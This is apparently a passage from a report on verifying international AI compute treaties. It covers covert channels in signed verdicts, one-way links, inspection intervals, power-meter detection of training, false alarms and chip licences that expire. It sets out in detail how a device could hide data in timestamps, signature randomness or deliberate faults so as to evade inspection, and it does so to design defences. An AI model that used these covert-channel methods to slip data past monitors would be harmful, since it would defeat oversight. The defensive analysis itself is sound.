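The Prover must also consider that the other side may have designed the guarantee processor to spy. The processor can read everything that passes through the AI chip, and it could hide some of this in data that look harmless. Cankaya's network taps send no timestamps for this reason. If each verdict included its time to the millisecond, the processor could hide about 10 bits in the last three digits, which nobody could check. Over 900,000 verdicts, that adds up to 1.1 megabytes, far too little for a large model's weights but plenty for a password or a list of the site's projects.

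American cryptographers encountered this problem during the Carter administration. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a security textbook, describes a plan to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos. The Soviet Union would have had to destroy every silo to be sure of hitting all the missiles. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send one signed bit, "missile" or "no missile", to show that there were no more than 100 missiles. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify the silo, since 2^10 is 1,024.

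According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), all the experts had approved the plan before Gus Simmons, a cryptographer at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, noticed that the signed answers could contain extra bits. The US National Security Agency agreed that the flaw existed in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States dropped the plan because of its cost. Some details are uncertain, and ScienceBlogs includes a reader's suggestion that the missiles were MX rather than Minuteman.

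*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how a hidden message can survive inspection. The sensor's host decrypts every outgoing message with its key and forwards the message only if the text is correct. But if two different encrypted versions decrypt to the same text, the sensor can send the first to signal 0 and the second to signal 1. The host finds the correct text each time, while the receiver learns an extra bit from the choice of version.

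Many signature schemes allow a huge number of versions. The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) uses a new random number k for each signature, whose first part is

r = (g^k mod p) mod q

where g, p and q are public. To hide ten bits, a device can try one k after another until ten agreed bits of r have the right values, which takes about 1,024 attempts on average. The signature is valid whichever k the device uses.

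Simmons found a much larger channel in a related scheme by ElGamal. A signature on the message m consists of two numbers, x and y, which satisfy

x = w^r mod p

m = u × x + r × y mod (p − 1)

Here w and p are public, u is the private key, and r is supposed to be random. A dishonest device can use its secret message as r, and an accomplice who knows u can solve the second equation for r. The hidden message can be as long as the open one. In modern signatures with a 256-bit random number, this method could hide 32 bytes in each verdict, or 28.8 megabytes across 900,000 verdicts.

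The accomplice needs the private key to use this larger channel, so the channel closes if nobody outside the device knows that key. Seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban offer a precedent, although the reason was different. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the keys had to be generated inside the sensor, after both sides had sealed it, so that neither side could disown a reading by blaming a defector for forging it. Generating the key inside the device does not prevent the trial-and-error method, because the accomplice does not need the key for it.

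### Leaving no room for a message

A fixed format removes the easiest ways to hide a message in a verdict. Each field has a set length and a short list of permitted values, unused bytes are zero, and the time is a day number that the site's staff can check. The entries also need a fixed order, such as by serial number, because a device could otherwise encode a message in their order.

For signatures, *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a fully deterministic scheme such as RSA, which the seismic sensors used to sign about 100 million bits a day. With a properly made key and no random padding, RSA allows only one valid signature per record, so the Prover's staff can rule out a hidden choice of signature using only the public key. Some newer schemes compute the "random" number from the record and the private key. An honest device always produces the same signature for a given record, but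 the staff would need the private key to check that the device is honest. RSA signatures are longer, at 384 bytes each with a common key size, so 900,000 verdicts need about 350 megabytes of signatures.

The Prover should be able to recompute every other outgoing value. Records are hashed with a random number to stop outsiders from guessing their contents. If the device chooses this number, it can leak data by trying different numbers until the hash contains particular bits. The Prover can supply the number instead. The Verifier can still rely on the hash, because the Prover can't find two records with the same hash.

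A device can also send a message by failing. Cankaya notes that every deliberate fault can leak one bit, and wants the two sides to agree on how many faults to allow before they suspect an attack. A fault can leak more than one bit if the log identifies each chip and day. If dishonest devices could coordinate their failures, choosing which one of 900,000 verdicts is missing would convey almost 20 bits. With one combined verdict per day, choosing which one of 90 days is missing would convey only about 6.5 bits.

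### One-way links and re-emitted light

Even if the data are clean, the signal that carries them can contain a message, for instance in its timing or in tiny changes of wavelength. Cankaya's design removes these from an outgoing optical signal in four steps:

1. The Verifier's device sends its data as light, and a splitter in the fibre gives the Prover a copy to check.
2. A gateway that belongs to the Prover converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the data on with its own laser. Hidden changes in the original light do not pass through.
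3. The gateway sends the data in batches or after random delays, so the original timing is lost.
4. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the Verifier's device, which compares it with what it sent.

The last step protects the Verifier against the Prover using the gateway to alter the data. If the copies differ, the device has to warn someone outside, but Cankaya leaves open what alarm channel would be secure enough. The delays also make dating slightly less precise. If the gateway holds a hash for up to an hour, the latest possible signing time is an hour later, which hardly matters for daily verdicts.

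The Verifier's challenges come in over a separate link. The sending device has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving device has a detector but no laser. Between them, an optical isolator lets light pass in only one direction. The Prover places splitters on both sides of the isolator and watches for light travelling backwards. Both parties can inspect these simple parts, and if staff can replace a part while the link is running, either party can demand it at short notice for laboratory tests.

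Data could also escape as radio waves or through the power cables. Cankaya considers keeping such leaks from the AI servers below kilobits per second far more achievable than eliminating them. That limit would not be enough for the sealed room where the Verifier's own computers examine the Prover's data, because even a few leaked bits could matter there. The room may need only three racks of equipment, so it is easier to guard than a whole data center. How to supply it with power securely is still an open question.

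### What comes in

The Verifier's nonces and other incoming data bring different risks for the Prover.

| Incoming item | Main risk | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A prearranged number activates a hidden function | Joint coin flip or dice, entered by hand |
| Signed epoch marker | The same, or a flaw in the software that reads it | Fixed format, checked before entry |
| Radio or satellite time | The antenna cable carries secrets out | Receiver outside the secure area, connected by a one-way fibre |
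| Revocation data or firmware | Malicious software | Write-once disk, examined by both sides |

A 128-bit nonce is too short to contain much software, but it could still act as a trigger. A dishonest guarantee processor might behave normally until a certain nonce arrives, then begin to hide secrets in its signatures. Choosing the nonce by a joint coin flip prevents this. To guard against the same attack through an epoch marker, the Prover can hash the marker together with its own random number and give the processors only the hash. Inspectors later receive the random number and recompute the hash. Nobody could have known the hash before the marker arrived, so it still shows that the answer is new.

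Larger files are more dangerous. Stuxnet, a computer virus that could spread on memory sticks, reached the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz and, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, destroyed about 1,000 of its 4,700 centrifuges. A memory stick also contains a small processor that can hide data or make the stick appear to the computer as a keyboard, while an optical disk has no electronics.

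Over a one-way link, the Verifier gets no confirmation that a marker has arrived, so an operator could excuse a missing verdict by claiming that the marker never came. Sending each marker several times a day would make this excuse less believable.

### A release on day 90

Inspectors can apply similar checks to a disk at a site that allows no outgoing fibre. At the example site, the release could proceed as follows:

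1. **Read-out.** The site's network feeds the log through a splitter to two computers, one trusted by each side. Each arranges the entries in a hash tree and computes its root, and the two roots must match.
2. **Commitment.** The inspectors copy the root onto paper as 64 characters. The site's staff check every character.
3. **Security review.** The site's security officers check the format, the signatures and every value they can recompute. They may withhold an entry but not edit one.
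4. **Copying.** The staff write the approved file to three write-once disks, one for each side and one in reserve. Both sides check that the disks are identical.
5. **Sealing.** Both sides put each disk in a numbered tamper-evident bag, sign across the seal and photograph it. The reserve disk stays in a safe with two locks.
6. **Transport.** One inspector carries the Verifier's disk and another carries the paper with the root and the seal numbers.
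7. **Arrival.** The Verifier compares the seal with the photograph, computes the root again and checks it against the paper.

The Verifier's read-out computer reads the log before the review, so it has to stay in the facility. The hosts will also want to know that it contains no hidden transmitter. The seismic sensors posed the same problem, and *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a solution called "cut and choose", in which one side supplies several devices and the other dismantles a sample. If the inspectors bring ten laptops, one of them rigged, and the hosts take nine apart, the hosts have a 90 percent chance of finding the rigged one.

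The inspectors could also carry secrets out. Cankaya suggests that the Prover may require teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

### Checking what the review removed

The inspectors have the root before the security officers begin their review. If the officers change or delete an entry, the root computed from the disk will no longer match the inspectors' copy. If the operator deleted entries before the read-out, the signed counter values will have gaps.

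When the officers withhold an entry, they replace it with its hash, which does not reveal the contents. The tree still has the same root, and the inspectors can count the withheld entries. The officers could also withhold a single field, such as a restart time, if the processor had hashed each field separately.

The operator would want to withhold any entries that show a violation, so the treaty would need to limit how many it can withhold. Suppose the operator may withhold 900 of 900,000 entries. That is less than 1 percent of the 114,688 verdicts affected by a training run like DeepSeek's, but it could be enough to hide a small violation. Inspectors might therefore insist that a computer inside the facility test the withheld entries and release only a "yes" or "no".

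### Information barriers in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors call such an arrangement an information barrier. An inspector may want to confirm that a container holds a warhead, but the full radiation measurements could reveal the warhead's design. The barrier is equipment that takes the measurements and shows only an agreed answer.

Cankaya cites two such systems. CIVET analyses the radiation with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows inspectors only whether the object passed. TRIS uses custom hardware for a single logical operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated a barrier of this kind to Russian specialists at the Los Alamos laboratory by measuring a classified plutonium component and displaying the results as red or green lights.

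The demonstration left open how an inspector can trust a green light. The inspector can examine the equipment before the test, but the host will not let it leave afterwards because it has handled secret data. The two sides can build identical copies and choose at random which one to use and which the inspector takes home to dismantle. This makes it risky to rig any copy, but it does not help if the inspector's laboratory can't recognise a hidden flaw.

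To count missiles, the superpowers eventually chose a method that needed no electronics in the silos. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the Soviet side could name 20 silos, which the Americans would then open for Soviet satellites to see. Such checks work for missiles but not for computing that finished weeks earlier.

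## How old a verdict may be, and what follows when one is missing

A complete and correctly dated set of verdicts is evidence only about the past. How old it is depends on how often inspectors come and how long the disk then takes to reach the people who check it. If a state can finish a forbidden job within that time, the verdicts may expose the job, but too late for anyone to stop it.

### From a violation to its discovery

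Suppose inspectors come every P days, and the security review, the journey home and the final checks take another d days. An operator who breaks the rule just after a visit has P + d days before the Verifier knows. One who breaks it just before a visit has only d days. For a violation at a random time, the wait for the next visit averages half the interval, so

longest delay = P + d

average delay = P/2 + d

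If visits are 90 days apart and review and transport take 14 days, the longest delay is 104 days and the average is 59. Weekly visits would cut the longest delay to 21 days, two thirds of it for review and transport.

The average is of little use if the operator knows the schedule, because it can start a training run the day after a visit. A 56-day run like DeepSeek's would then end 34 days before the next visit and 48 days before the Verifier had checked the evidence. Unannounced visits make this harder to plan. The last column of the table assumes that the operator starts at the best time it can.

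| Schedule | Visits a year | Average wait for a visit | Longest wait | Chance that a 56-day run ends before a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, every 90 days | 4 | 45 days | 90 days | 100 percent |
| Unannounced, with a 1 in 90 chance each day | 4 on average | 90 days | No limit | 53 percent |
| Both together | 8 on average | 33 days | 90 days | 53 percent |
| Fixed, every 45 days | 8 | 23 days | 45 days | None |

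Random visits double the average wait because they sometimes leave long gaps, and a violation is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. With the same eight visits a year, a fixed 45-day schedule does better than the mixed one against a 56-day run. The fixed schedule offers no protection during a ten-day violation, while the mixed one has an 11 percent chance of interrupting it. Surprise visits are also more likely to catch an operator before it has finished backfilling a log or correcting a clock.

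The inspectors should decide each day whether to visit, regardless of when they last came. If they always made exactly one surprise visit between two fixed ones, an operator could wait for the surprise visit and then start a violation. In 38 percent of intervals, the operator would still have at least 56 days before the next fixed visit.

Nuclear inspectors make both announced and unannounced visits. According to its safeguards glossary, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may make some routine inspections without notice. To support short-notice random inspections, plant operators can send frequent declarations to a secure electronic mailbox, so the agency has the figures before the operators learn of a visit. An AI site that sent out a daily hash would likewise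 commit itself before learning of a visit.

### What a site can compute in that time

Whether 104 days is too long depends on what the site can do in 104 days. If a forbidden run needs H operations, and the site has N chips that each perform a useful operations a second, the run takes

days = H ÷ (N × a × 86,400)

The next table assumes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip and no loss of speed when many chips work together.

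| Forbidden run | 10,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A run like DeepSeek's (114,688 chip-days) | 11.5 days | 14 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 29 days | 35 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 operations | About 4 years | 72 days |

In 90 days, the 10,000-chip site performs about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is three times the 10^25 threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

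The assumed chip speed is realistic for NVIDIA's H100. Shavit's figures imply about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and real training runs reach roughly 40 percent of that. Meta reported between 380 and 430 trillion operations a second per chip for Llama 3. NVIDIA rates its newer Blackwell B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 in the same number format, so at 40 percent of that speed, 200,000 of them would need only about 32 days for 5 × 10^26 operations.

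The size of the largest run is harder to check because developers rarely publish it. Ansari cites a doubling time of about six months for frontier training. Wasil and colleagues estimate 10^25 operations for 2024, and five doublings in two and a half years would bring that to 3.2 × 10^26. So 5 × 10^26 is a reasonable figure for a very large run in late 2026, but it may soon be too low.

To stop a run before it ends, the Verifier needs

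P + d + r < T

where r is the time it takes to respond and T is the length of the run. At the 200,000-chip site, with 14 days for review and 14 for the response, visits would have to come at least every 44 days. At the 10,000-chip site, yearly visits would be frequent enough for a run of 5 × 10^26. But if the rule forbids all training, that site could finish a run like DeepSeek's in less time than the review takes. No schedule of visits would let the Verifier stop it, so the Verifier would need evidence that leaves the site every day, or inspectors who live there.

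The inspection interval should also take into account all the chips that a state could link together, because counting those at a single site may understate its capacity. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheating state could spread one training run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty linked sites of 10,000 chips would have the capacity of the larger site in the table, though slow connections between them would reduce their speed.

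### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA similarly starts by asking how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. In its glossary, the agency calls this the conversion time. It also defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

| Diverted material | Conversion time |
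|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates are deliberately cautious. They assume that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the process and has built the rest of the bomb. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guideline that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency may accept longer times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

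In practice, the agency's goals match conversion times only loosely. Its traditional goals are one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A month is at least three times the conversion time for metal.

An AI treaty could make the same cautious assumption, that the state has its code, data and staff ready and needs only computing time. It could also borrow the distinction between abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. Deadlines help against abrupt diversion, but inspectors also need a running total of missing verdicts to guard against protracted diversion. If 9,000 verdicts, about 1 percent of the total, went missing at every inspection of the example site, the missing chip-days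 would be enough for a run like DeepSeek's after 13 inspections, or just over three years.

### A deadline that gets shorter

The conversion time for plutonium has barely changed in decades, but the corresponding time for AI shrinks as states add chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a treaty under which a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI, while their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

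The leader can stay ahead only if detecting the violation and restarting its own work together take less than the catch-up time. With a detection delay of 104 days, it would have about 260 days to respond at the start but only about 70 after two years. A treaty with an inspection interval fixed at signature would therefore become weaker each year.

Gan also calculates how much monitoring it takes to make cheating a bad bet. If findings arrive at random, m per month on average, the chance of a finding within a window of w months is

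1 − e^(−m × w)

With his illustrative payoffs, deterrence at the start requires a monthly detection rate m of about 0.032, which gives a 32 percent chance of a finding within the 12-month window. If unannounced visits took place about every three months, each would need a 10 percent chance of revealing the violation at the start and a 20 percent chance after two years.

A state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To hold that figure to 5 percent, a Verifier would need each visit to have a 75 percent chance of success at the start. After two years, it would need a visit about every 58 days, even if inspectors never missed anything. Monitoring on this scale may cost more than either country gains from the treaty. In Gan's main example, even the cheaper monitoring needed only for deterrence becomes too expensive after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if its cost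 is halved.

These dates depend on assumed values, as Gan acknowledges. He also assumes that every finding is true, which removes the problem of false alarms.

Aarne and Petrie reach a more hopeful result with a simpler model. Their agreement is stable if

U × (1 − p) × w < 1

Here U is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. With U at 1.5 and p at 0.1, the agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie argue that quick detection should keep w closer to 0.5, because the other side can respond before the cheating state has built a large lead. But if U is 2, w has to stay below 0.56, which allows little delay in detection. In the model, losing the race is no better than a global catastrophe, and they concede that this may understate the temptation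 to cheat.

### When the verdict is not there

The arithmetic so far assumes that the log contains a "not kept" verdict. An operator who has broken the rule would rather withhold the verdict and offer an excuse. The table lists three innocent reasons for a missing verdict, with evidence that could help inspectors test each one.

| Innocent reason | What the inspectors find | How a cheat could imitate it | Evidence that helps |
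|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | A jump in the clock readings and a restart | Cut power only to the guarantee processor | A power meter, or the AI chip's own count of operations |
| Failed clock battery | Verdicts marked "date unknown" | Drain the battery | Clock comparisons with other chips, or hashes held by a witness device |
| Refused access | No verdicts, or late ones | Declare a military emergency | Hashes received before the refusal |

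A verdict that arrives late can be as good as one that arrives on time if its hash left the site on schedule. Without that hash, the inspectors should treat the day's verdict as missing.

A power meter owned by the Verifier could cover gaps in the log without help from the chips. In the most common way of training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that finds this rhythm even when the operator hides the training among declared work with finished models. It catches most disguised long runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers found still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. On the same chips, a 56-day run would take 108 days and no longer fit between two visits.

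The detector looks for chips that work in step, so it might miss training in which they don't. Ansari, writing half a year earlier, found no published false-positive rates for power-based detection and warned that climate models and other heavy computing can look like AI training. A detailed power record would also show when a military site was busy, so its security officers might agree only to a sealed meter that inspectors read just for the hours when verdicts are missing.

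Refused access is harder to judge because a state can have real reasons to keep foreigners out. If unusual circumstances force a state to limit nuclear inspections for an extended period, it must promptly agree on other arrangements with the IAEA. The agency's director general then reports those arrangements to its governing board. An AI treaty could likewise require the host to offer a substitute, such as sealing the log in front of a third country's diplomats. Inspectors would then get the evidence later, but the operator could not use the delay to rewrite it.

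### The price of a false alarm

If every missing verdict counted as a violation, the example site would be accused at every inspection, because roughly 485 interruptions are expected between inspections. A better rule would raise an alarm only when the number of missing verdicts exceeds a threshold. If the failures were independent and each caused one missing verdict, an honest site would have more than 550 missing verdicts in only about 0.15 percent of inspections.

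A real failure often causes many verdicts to go missing at once. One day without power would leave the site missing 10,000 verdicts, so inspectors should count that as a single incident and look for separate evidence that the chips were off. To hide a run like DeepSeek's behind a false power outage, an operator would have to claim that the whole site was without power for eleven and a half days.

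Small error rates add up across a treaty. Suppose 20 sites each have four inspections a year, one inspection in 50 covers a real violation, and the alarm detects 90 percent of violations. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the Verifier would receive about four false alarms a year and fewer than two true ones. Governments would soon learn to ignore the alarms. At a rate of 0.15 percent, there would be about one false alarm every eight years.

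A high threshold lets an operator hide small violations. How much this matters depends on the rule. Five hundred missing chip-days amount to about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, or 0.17 percent of a cap of 10^25 operations. Under a ban on all training, that much computing would be enough to train a small model.

### From an explanation to a presumption of guilt

Most proposals do not cover what happens after the Verifier detects something. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, lists among its limitations that it does not specify what response should follow detection or what would make that response a deterrent. It adds that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before the technology does.

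The mildest response to a missing verdict is to ask the operator for an explanation. The explanation is more useful if the operator volunteers it. Under nuclear safeguards, a state must file a special report when it loses more than a set amount of material, or when something unexpectedly changes the agreed cameras or seals. A treaty could require an AI site to report each failed guarantee processor within a day, by telephone if necessary. An operator who first mentioned a three-week failure on day 90 would also have broken the reporting rule.

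If the explanation is weak, the Verifier can ask for an extra inspection. Most nuclear agreements require the state and the agency to consult at once when a special inspection may be needed, and the agency can then gain access to additional places if the state agrees. "Managed access" lets the host cover or remove sensitive items as long as inspectors can still answer their question. At an AI site, inspectors might examine only the failed processors and the meter readings.

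The last step is to presume a violation when a verdict is missing, unless the operator can show otherwise. This removes the incentive to delete bad verdicts, which exists whenever a missing verdict carries a smaller penalty than one that reads "not kept". But a strict presumption also punishes honest sites for broken equipment, and lets a rival make a site look guilty by sabotaging its equipment.

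Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", which softens the presumption. The site registers what its chips did, the Verifier checks the entries, and the site shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Each missing verdict counts as a day of forbidden work, but only the total matters. Under a 10^25 cap, an alarm would require about 289,000 missing chip-days, which no plausible series of honest failures would produce in 90 days. They caution that the argument is difficult to make with most ways of classifying a chip's work. Compute accounting also gives no clear threshold when the rule forbids all training, so the parties would have to agree on the smallest run they care about.

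If the operator has 7 days to explain and the extra inspection takes another 14, the longest delay grows from 104 days to 125. That is well beyond the 72 days in which the 200,000-chip site could finish its run.

### Chips that stop by themselves

An automatic stop would remove most of that delay. If each chip needs a new licence every V days, and the Verifier renews it only after receiving satisfactory verdicts, a cheat can run its chips for at most V days before they stop. At the 200,000-chip site, a 30-day licence would limit a forbidden run to about 2 × 10^26 operations, 40 percent of the run in the example. A 90-day licence would allow 6.2 × 10^26, more than the whole run.

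These figures assume that the operator can't slow the chip's clock or hoard licences. O'Gara and colleagues recommend real-time clocks partly because an owner can't hoard licences that expire on a calendar date. They also suggest that a chip might take protective action when the sensors that correct its clock give abnormal readings. On a military site, a faulty thermometer could then cause a shutdown.

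The main argument for automatic stopping is that it doesn't depend on political courage. A government that discovers a violation may hesitate to accuse a powerful rival, and the forbidden run would continue in the meantime. Aarne and Petrie add that an agreement based only on verification leaves each side with a large stock of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, both could immediately use them for everything it had forbidden.

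They also give reasons for caution. A state willing to break the rules openly could move its work to chips without the device, so enforcement at a few selected sites adds little to verification. If one state found a software flaw that unlocked all its own chips, its rivals' chips would still be restricted. Stopping the chips also doesn't erase the partly trained model, which the operator could carry to a secret site.

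A more basic objection is that militaries would not want computers that a rival can switch off by withholding a licence renewal. In a crisis, the Verifier might do this to gain an advantage, or fighting might prevent couriers from delivering the renewal. Sealed spare licences would keep the chips running, but 90 days of spares would also give a cheat another 90 days of computing.

### Rules with an expiry date

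An appendix by Aarne and Petrie treats this conflict in the most detail. In their basic scheme, the rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, and a group of major states, the approvers, must all sign each new version. Each version has a lifetime of, say, three months. An onboard clock tracks this lifetime, and the device locks down if no new version arrives in time. The earliest versions might last only a month, so that the states could fix mistakes quickly.

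Petrie and Aarne explain that updates must be forced if the device has to enforce new rules, because an owner could otherwise escape those rules by not installing the update. If the device only reports on what a chip does, updates can be voluntary, because each report identifies the rules behind it and the Verifier can detect that a site is using old ones.

Expiry could let any one approving state demand concessions from the others, because every chip would eventually stop if that state refused to sign. A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips would have the strongest reason to refuse. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose letting a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the lifetime of the existing rules.

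The right number is disputed because each choice protects against one abuse and permits another.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can stop a state's chips | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | Nobody, if that state is an approver | The state secretly extends old rules for its own chips |
| Two of three | The other two together | Two blocs make demands of the third |
| All | Any approver | One state holds everyone hostage |

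If one signature were enough to extend the rules, an armed force would have little to fear from an automatic stop, since its own government could always sign. But the stop would not restrain that government either. If all signatures were required, the stop would restrain the government, but the armed force would have reason to fear it.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical ways to prevent secret extensions. Chips could prove which version they are running, although a state could claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. The approvers could also keep their signing keys in guarantee processors that number every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

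They mention a compromise that would suit the example site. When its rules expire, a chip could fall back on a permanent "baseline" that still allows harmless work, such as running approved models. The site could keep using its finished models during a diplomatic dispute but could not train new ones. They expect this to be very hard to build in early versions.

Hardware for automatic stopping is still years away. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties, including built-in enforcement, are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. The Verifier can do without automatic stopping at a site where a forbidden run would take years, because it has time to ask questions and send inspectors. The argument for automatic stopping is strongest at very large sites, but those are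 also the sites a military would least want a rival to control.

### Inspectors in place of better chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access could substitute for such hardware until it exists. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their work, inspectors could begin counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking a building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

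Inspectors with physical access can also limit what a site can do between visits. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network capacity especially promising. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger volume of data chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. If the limit worked, a missing verdict would matter less, because each group would have to train alone. At the assumed speed, 128 chips perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, less than a twentieth of 10^25.

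Later training methods may need less communication, so the limit would have to change. The limit also depends on cameras and seals that the operator could attack between visits, although inspectors can recognise a new cable more easily than a flaw inside a chip.

Armed forces would dislike having inspectors in their server rooms, but they have accepted comparable intrusions before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and that states let inspectors get close to sensitive equipment. A government that refuses chips with an expiry date may have to accept either more frequent inspections or a smaller site.
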